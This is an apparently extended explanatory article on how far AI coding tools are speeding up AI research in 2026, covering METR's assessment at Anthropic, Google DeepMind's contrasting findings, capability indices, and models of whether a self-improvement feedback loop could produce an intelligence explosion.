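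Human review couldn't keep up, even though each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, but this measure misses defects that take months to appear. The company kept most of its gain partly because it accepted less human checking. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. It now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

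The gain was also larger in newer projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance.

### Trials and self-reports

A randomized trial avoids the problem that keen users differ from reluctant ones. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

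METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for newcomers, though the uncertainty ranges of both estimates included no effect. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the largest gains, and METR considers its results a likely lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up at 6%, or about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

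Surveys give higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people also use AI for less valuable tasks, such as building a dashboard they would have done without. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains.

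Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median was only two times in February, with an earlier model. He doubts that either gain was that large and cites outside estimates of about 1.6 times.

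Some direct measurements are even higher, but like self-reported speed, they count work that people would not have chosen to do without AI. METR (2026) estimated from work logs that seven of its staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, and called this a soft upper bound on their real gain. Epoch AI had AI models judge how long the work of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. By that estimate, on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026 they did work that would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted, compared with 2% a year earlier.

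The evidence fits a researcher uplift at Anthropic of between 1.5 and 2.5 in mid-2026. Values near 2.5 require most of the extra code to be about as useful as the old code, and the GitHub data gives little support for that.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of AI progress

Even a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't make twice as much progress, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt estimates the relationship as

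research progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Both quantities are multiples of their old levels. AI that writes code doesn't supply more chips, so it contributes only through the first term. Kwa applies the formula to his uplift of 2.83 and gets an R&D speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The uplift would have to reach about 3.5 to double the pace of research.

These exponents are educated guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for the first one, which would turn the same uplift into a speed-up of 1.37 or 2.07. He adds that only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from training models with more computing power, which faster research doesn't provide. An R&D speed-up of 1.77 would therefore make overall AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

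The next table follows the eightfold rise in code through these steps, using Rush's discount, Kwa's central estimate and no discount at all.

| | Rush's discount | Kwa's central estimate | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Equivalent amount of old code | 2.5 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| R&D speed-up | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

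All three results are compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic also estimated that a doubling would require an uplift roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt thinks about a fivefold uplift would be enough, so either Anthropic considers computing power much more important than he does, or it doesn't take its staff's fourfold estimate literally.

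Kwa's central estimate is that a 700% increase in code leads to a 150% increase in what researchers get done and a 40% to 45% increase in the pace of AI progress. Kwa also estimates that computing power triples each year, which would multiply research progress by about 1.6 under Greenblatt's formula. One year of growth in computing power therefore adds about as much to research as AI coding tools have contributed so far.

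## Whether AI capabilities are now rising faster

If AI coding tools have made AI progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, each new model should be a bigger improvement on the last or arrive sooner. In autumn 2026, two groups looked for this speed-up inside leading AI companies. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI research.

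### How an index shows a change of pace

Both groups relied on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model earns a high score by doing well on benchmarks where most other models do poorly. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI.

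The index is logarithmic, like the Elo scale in chess, so a straight line means exponential growth, and a steepening line means progress has sped up in percentage terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it put the slope of its own line at about 13.6 points a year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that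 conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and its reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the index result but have to trust METR on most of the rest.

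The table shows how fast capabilities have risen since October 2025 compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

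At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would gain about 26 points a year instead of 13.6. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the index alone can't establish that progress has accelerated. METR's overall judgment also draws on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on its team agreed with that judgment.

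METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or other developers may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would make their scores less reliable. Anthropic may also have improved slowly for a time before late 2025. If it now improves at the same pace as the whole field, the two figures imply that it used to improve at only about three-quarters of that pace, so some of its doubling would be catching up.

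All these numbers are for tasks with an exact definition of success. Press summaries often left out that limit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI has added about 80% of the old pace and everything else has added about 20%. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors likely played a larger role in late 2025.

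METR used Anthropic's data on training compute to rule out faster compute growth as the cause of the acceleration. Companies have long trained each generation of models with more computing power than the last, so the old trend already includes that benefit. Training compute could explain a steeper trend only if it had begun to grow faster than before. METR is less confident about what did cause the acceleration, but other resources, such as staff, remain possible explanations. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

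An extra 0.8 is well above the 0.2 to 0.5 that Anthropic's code output suggests for mid-2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, calculates that doubling the overall pace would require a researcher uplift from AI of about 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 by now. Estimates of the uplift for the middle of the year are 1.5 to 2.5. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in their own work at about 12 times, but they voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

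Either AI's help grew a great deal within a few months, or the true acceleration is near the low end of METR's range. If the pace has risen to 1.4 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has added about 30% of the old pace, which fits the evidence from code. AI's help may still have grown that quickly, because Anthropic's staff were using stronger internal models by October. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

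### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version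 implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, says that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction, because models had come close to the top score on its best tests. METR (2026) had criticised the company's previous risk report in May for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it.

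Cotra reads the November assessment as evidence that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, and the company wrote in its share prospectus that it might do so imminently. However, the baseline in Anthropic's policy is the fastest sustained pace of the past, whereas METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months that may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained pace was a quarter higher than that average, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.5 on Anthropic's baseline.

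### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model a few weeks before METR's findings, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of building better AI, as opposed to single steps such as writing code. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, by about 0.1 points a month. Google and Anthropic use different units, so we can't compare this rate with Anthropic's 13.6 points a year. We can only compare the shapes of the two lines, and Google's had not become steeper.

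Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An engineer who tells an AI agent what to build and corrects its first attempt may write none of the code and still be necessary. The 88% is therefore compatible with Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of code written by AI, and the two companies may be closer in this respect than they appear from these figures.

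Argon scored above the trend, and Google credited the extra gain to more computing power and organisational investment. Outside tests also put Argon well ahead of earlier Gemini models, but the size of the gain depends on which model it is compared with. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 points on a separate index, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was Google's last proprietary model above its smaller Flash class and was more than seven months old. Argon was only 12 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Google had already made almost half of the gain with a smaller model.

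On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

His statement and the October report can both be true, because one is about causes and the other about pace. Suppose that harder problems alone would have cut Google's pace to 70% of its old level, but AI made research 1.43 times as fast. The pace would then stay about the same. Chip research followed a similar pattern for decades, as better tools and more researchers made up for harder problems. Companies can also release models more often without making faster progress. If Google released twice as many Gemini models a year but each improved half as much on the last, the index would rise at the same rate as before.

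AI's contribution may also have grown in the two months after Google wrote its report, though that is a short time for any growth to show in finished models. The report is stronger evidence about pace because it rests on a series of scores. An executive's view of what caused recent gains can't show that the gains are speeding up.

Another possibility is that Anthropic has sped up and Google hasn't. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI speeds up Google DeepMind's work much less than Anthropic's, because Google DeepMind's models are worse at coding and research and its staff probably use them less. It adds that the difference would shrink if most of those staff were using Anthropic's models under a deal between the companies. Any handicap from weaker models may not last, since Argon matched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model at the time, on Artificial Analysis' index.

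### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is expressed in hours, which, unlike index points, have an everyday meaning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, its time horizon is four hours, however quickly the model works.

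The original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a rate that multiplies them by 3.3 in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figure, a doubling about every 3.6 months, which multiplies them tenfold in a year. The growth of time horizons has clearly sped up since the early 2020s.

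METR's time horizons give less support for the pace having doubled since October 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on the previous version of the plot at about four months. If the whole field had sped up 1.9-fold from that rate, horizons would now double about every two months. The change from 4 to 3.6 months in the updated plot is an acceleration of only 11%, and METR changed the task set at the same time, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.

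The update covers public models, while the Anthropic assessment includes unreleased ones, so the two results don't contradict each other. A company's internal models could have pulled ahead of the public trend. But judged by the time horizons alone, the past year would probably look like more of the same fast exponential growth.

METR also tested models on work that depends on judgment, and they did much worse. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer confirms are correct, but nobody can check as quickly whether a research direction was a good choice. AI research needs both kinds of work, so an index built from checkable tasks could keep rising faster while models' ability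 to run a research programme improves slowly.

### An earlier doubling

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration around April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons around October 2024.

At that time AI wrote only a small share of the code even at Anthropic, so AI assistance is unlikely to have caused the near-doubling in 2024. Epoch AI points instead to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to more use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. The 2024 case shows that a new method can speed up progress without help from AI that does research. A doubling in 2026 therefore does not by itself prove feedback, and METR's conclusion that AI caused it depends on its other evidence.

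In a separate study of four measures, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress sped up on three of the measures. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, a single straight line best fit the results, perhaps because models get only five attempts to submit working code. The acceleration may partly reflect models using more computing power on each problem, which helps less when attempts are limited.

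METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after this earlier change. If both findings are right, the pace for all developers rose 1.9-fold in 2024 and another 1.4-fold after October 2025, to about 2.7 times the 2023 pace. That figure is rough because the two estimates use different data. The combined rise looks more like an explosion than either change does alone, but the two increases had different causes, so they are weak evidence that a third will follow.

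### What can create or hide an acceleration

The choice of units matters more for measuring acceleration than for ranking models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no good "y-axis", meaning no scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. Suppose three models, each a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. The yearly gain appears to double. Another index could score the same models at 100, 115 and 130, which keeps their order but removes the acceleration. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how large this effect can be with real data. Hours are a more natural unit, but going from 100-hour tasks to 200-hour tasks may not be the same size of step as going from one hour to two.

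Developers can also raise a score by tuning a model to the tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own index overstate its models' capabilities. If every model gets the same boost, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same, so tuning creates a false acceleration only if developers do more of it over time.

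Saturated tests can understate progress. If a model already passes 98% of a test, its successor can gain at most two points, however much better it is. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so its index depends on the few tests that are still hard. Real progress could be faster than the index shows, or a lucky result on one hard test could move the index.

Release dates can also distort a trend. Suppose a lab's best model improves by one point every month. If the lab releases a model finished in January in July, and one finished in July in September, the public sees a gain of six points in two months, although the lab never sped up. Delays that grew longer would similarly hide a real acceleration. METR avoided much of this problem by dating each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

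Researchers also choose the date of the supposed break. Because scores are noisy, someone who looks for the date that makes the change largest will usually find an apparent break. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a range of almost nine points, from 129.9 to 138.7. That is more than the seven points by which the best score among non-reasoning models rose between May 2024 and February 2025. A gradually steepening curve can also look like two straight lines with a break between them, and Epoch AI found that several other accelerating curves fitted its data well.

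The frontier (the best score by any developer) can start rising faster even when no developer speeds up, because the lead can pass to a developer that was already improving faster. If one lab starts at 130 points and gains 10 a year, while another starts at 120 and gains 20 a year, the second takes the lead after a year, and the frontier's pace doubles from 10 to 20 points a year. A similar shift may explain the faster growth in AI revenue. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Over that time Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold.

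Extra spending can cause a real acceleration without any self-improvement, but the faster pace lasts only while the budget keeps growing faster than before. Google gives this kind of explanation for Argon. METR's evidence on training compute partly addresses this concern for Anthropic, though hiring could still explain some of the change.

### A jump, a faster pace or a rising pace

A year of progress at twice the old pace, even if real, could lead to very different futures. The next table measures progress from October 2025 in years of progress at the old pace, and each row after the first begins with a year at twice that pace.

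| What happens | By October 2026 | By October 2027 | By October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old pace continues | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One jump, then the old pace | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The pace doubles once | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The pace doubles every year | 2 | 6 | 14 |

A single jump might come from one unusually large model. If the pace doubles once and then stays constant, the result is fast but steady exponential growth. Only the last row describes an intelligence explosion.

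When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it seemed reasonable to see the model as a single jump in capabilities. It scored about 5.8 points above the old trend line, or five months of progress at the old pace. The next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, and that later models could return to a slower pace.

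Later models made a one-time jump less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that capabilities jumped once with Mythos and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but that Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit this explanation. METR judged that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change of trend more plausible than a one-time jump.

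There is much less evidence that the pace is still rising. The estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9 with the newest internal models. It should have fallen as more months of ordinary progress came in if capabilities had simply jumped once, and stayed about the same if the pace had doubled once. But a rise of 0.2 is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

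Another year of data would help if the tests can still distinguish the best models. By October 2027, the average pace since the break would be 1.5 times the old pace after a single jump, 2 times if the pace had doubled once, and 3 times if it had doubled every year. METR's present interval would barely exclude yearly doubling and could not separate the other two cases.

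## Whether a speed-up can feed itself

Capability scores can't yet show whether the pace of AI progress will keep rising. Another approach is to ask whether each speed-up would be large enough to cause the next. It would if better AI added research capacity faster than the remaining improvements got harder to find.

### When AI is the research staff

In the research equation, progress depends on research effort L, which has so far meant mostly people. If AI did all the research, L would equal the computing power available for it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A:

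L = C × A

If a new version of the software does the same work on half the chips, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. Putting this L into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so the feedback exponent p rises from 1 − β, its value for a fixed human staff, to 1 + λ − β. With C fixed, progress speeds up only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Ord credits Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec with taking the same step decades ago. He also points out that A here measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers. That makes it something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

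Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. The table starts from that pace, and its second column assumes λ is 0.5.

| p | r | First three doublings (months) | First ten doublings (months) | Tenth doubling alone (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 19 | 84 | 11.2 |
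| 1.0 | 1 | 18 | 60 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 1.25 | 17 | 45 | 3.2 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 15 | 28 | 0.9 |

At p = 1.1 the formula reaches infinity after about 90 months, while at p = 0.9 growth slows forever. Yet the faster loop reaches an eightfold gain only two and a half months sooner. A loop that narrowly passes the threshold would therefore look like ordinary exponential growth for years.

The starting pace can matter more than the exponent. Forethought expects full automation to bring a large initial jump in research capacity, because the chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. It suggests, as a ballpark figure, that software might then double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every time in the table would be a sixth as long. The fading loop at p = 0.9 would then complete ten doublings in 14 months, half the time the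 loop at p = 1.3 takes with a six-month first doubling.

### Estimates of r for AI software

AI has never done all of its own research, so estimates of r come from years when people did it. Researchers compare how fast the software improved with how fast research effort grew. The same method gives an r of about 5 for chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new estimates of this kind. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a central estimate of 1.4 for r.

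Ho and Whitfill (2025) later also estimated r for language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Tadepalli measured efficiency mainly by how much computing power a trained model needs to reach a given test score, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
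| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Amount of practice needed in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming, used in planning | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI efficiency at a fixed level of performance | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 | Tadepalli |

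Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill conclude that an explosion is at least hard to rule out, but they also describe serious problems with the data. Counting researchers, for instance, doesn't measure changes in their ability. Much of the evidence also concerns the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI models that can work as researchers depends on the cost of running them.

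Tadepalli's central estimate of the return, 1.07, is based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. If the return were about 6% lower, it would fall below 1. Even if 1.07 is exactly right, ten doublings, the first taking six months, would take 49 to 54 months in total for λ between 0.5 and 1, compared with 60 months under steady exponential growth.

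Tadepalli's second condition is that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough that they don't hold up the rest. This looks easier to meet. The central return is 3.45, based on the growth of METR's time horizons, though the range runs from 0.6 to 8.2. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence.

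Forethought's own figure for r involves more judgment. Forethought raises the efficiency estimates by up to a factor of two for improvements such as better prompting, which multiply the gains from training, and perhaps by two again because new software can do things the old software couldn't. That gives roughly 1 to 4. It then cuts the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had growing computing power and a closed loop would not. A factor of two either way is larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1, so these adjustments affect the answer more than the measurements do.

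### Experiments need chips too

The equation L = C × A includes only the chips that run AI researchers, but AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

In Ryan Greenblatt's formula for AI research, progress rises with the 0.55 power of labour and the 0.45 power of computing power. If researchers and chips grew equally fast in the period when r was 1.4, then with only labour growing, r falls to 0.55 × 1.4, or 0.77, and the gains fade. For r to stay above 1 without more chips, it would have had to be at least 1.82 in that period.

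Better software might restore the lost part by letting the same chips run more experiments. If doubling efficiency halves the computing power each experiment needs, the chips can run twice as many and r returns to 1.4. Forethought relies on this argument. It adds that researchers can sometimes avoid large experiments, because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also find bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early.

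None of this helps much if labs have to test ideas on models that use as much computing power as the best ones. A lab would then use each gain in efficiency to make the test model more capable, and the number of experiments would stay the same.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, extra labour can keep research growing with a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, the fixed supply eventually limits what extra labour can add. Their baseline estimate is above 1, but Tadepalli notes that their estimates range down to no substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether larger models need larger experiments.

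They propose a direct test in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI labour instead of people to save money. More cheaply, companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

AI systems doing research also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share was probably tiny at the start, but a company that keeps moving chips to AI labour will eventually have to give up experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that training data could also run short.

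### How much past progress depended on scale

Growing computing power may have helped software progress by allowing larger models, apart from any effect on the number of experiments, because some designs save a larger share of computing power in larger models. Suppose a new model design saves 20% of the computing power for a small model and 90% for a very large one. It makes the small model 1.25 times as efficient and the large one 10 times as efficient. As a company moves from small models to large ones, its measured efficiency gain from the same design grows eightfold.

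Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The innovations they examined made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but those that work better at larger scale account for a factor of 2,700, leaving a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year. If a self-improvement loop with a fixed supply of chips could improve no faster than that, r would be about 0.1.

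Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* adds that most software progress may have come from better training data, and much of the measured efficiency gain from a few innovations whose benefits appear at large scale. Both possibilities weaken the case for expecting AI researchers to produce a long series of new algorithms. The article still describes some earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion as too conservative.

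The 9% figure is probably too low as a forecast because it leaves out everything discovered after 2023 and most improvements outside the main phase of training. AI researchers would also start with today's very large stock of chips, and there may be many innovations left to find that nobody could have tested on smaller machines. After adjusting for better hardware, falling prices for running openly available models imply that efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 1.4. So the choice of efficiency measure alone can move r from far below the threshold to well above it. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion happened in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

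### The strength of the loop today

While people still do part of the research, the feedback loop is weaker than a closed loop, in which AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the weaker loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, about 60% of what is required, though they think the figure has been rising.

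The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the same paper cites another estimate of a tenfold yearly gain from all software improvements combined. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, which today's loop would already exceed.

Studying one company can also miss part of the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that companies that share improvements can form a self-amplifying system even if none of them could do so alone. For example, an improvement at any of three companies might lead to further improvements 0.6 times as large at that company and 0.25 times as large at each of the other two, which copy it. Alone, each company's improvements would shrink with every round, but across all three, the further improvements add up to 1.1 times the original, so progress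 would speed up.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter generations

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but a new model can't help build its successor until it exists. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short to notice. For AI, one step may last months. Ord calls the time taken by one full cycle of the loop its generation time.

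Capability can reach infinity on a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit before then. If every turn takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the improvements become.

The table compares two loops that each start with a three-month generation that doubles capability. In the left loop, every generation takes three months but brings twice as many doublings as the last. In the right loop, every generation brings one doubling but takes half as long as the last.

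| Generation | Fixed time: month finished | Fixed time: capability | Shrinking time: month finished | Shrinking time: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 128 | 5.25 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 32,768 | 5.6 | 16 |
| Later | | finite at every date | | infinite at month 6 |

The fixed-time loop outgrows every exponential, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but it never reaches infinity. The other loop reaches infinity with much smaller improvements, but only if its generations shorten fast enough. If the first generation took 3 months and the next ones took a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, their total length would still grow without limit.

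Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord concludes that this is a rare exception in the continuous equations but becomes the normal case once generations take time. In the continuous equations it happens, for example, if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind because he found infinite knowledge in a finite world hard to explain.

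The main delay for AI software is training. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. Forethought thinks training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because better algorithms can also shorten training. A company that makes training 30 times as efficient could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model.

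Ord doubts that anyone can repeat this indefinitely. Some loops can already run in seconds, such as an AI system redesigning its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work. But he expects such gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. If generations could get no shorter than a month and each doubled capability, capability would settle into exponential growth of 4,096-fold a year. That would not be an explosion in the strict sense, but it would be much faster than the fourfold yearly improvement of software that doubles every six months.

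He therefore expects growth in any explosion to start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the generations, continue at a steady machine pace and finally level off. He thinks even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress each year.

### Loops through chip design and chip production

So far C has stayed fixed, but AI could also raise it by designing better chips or running the factories that make them. Davidson and colleagues compare these loops with the software loop. Their estimates of the chance that each loop accelerates are rough guesses that treat the loops separately and ignore regulation and conflict.

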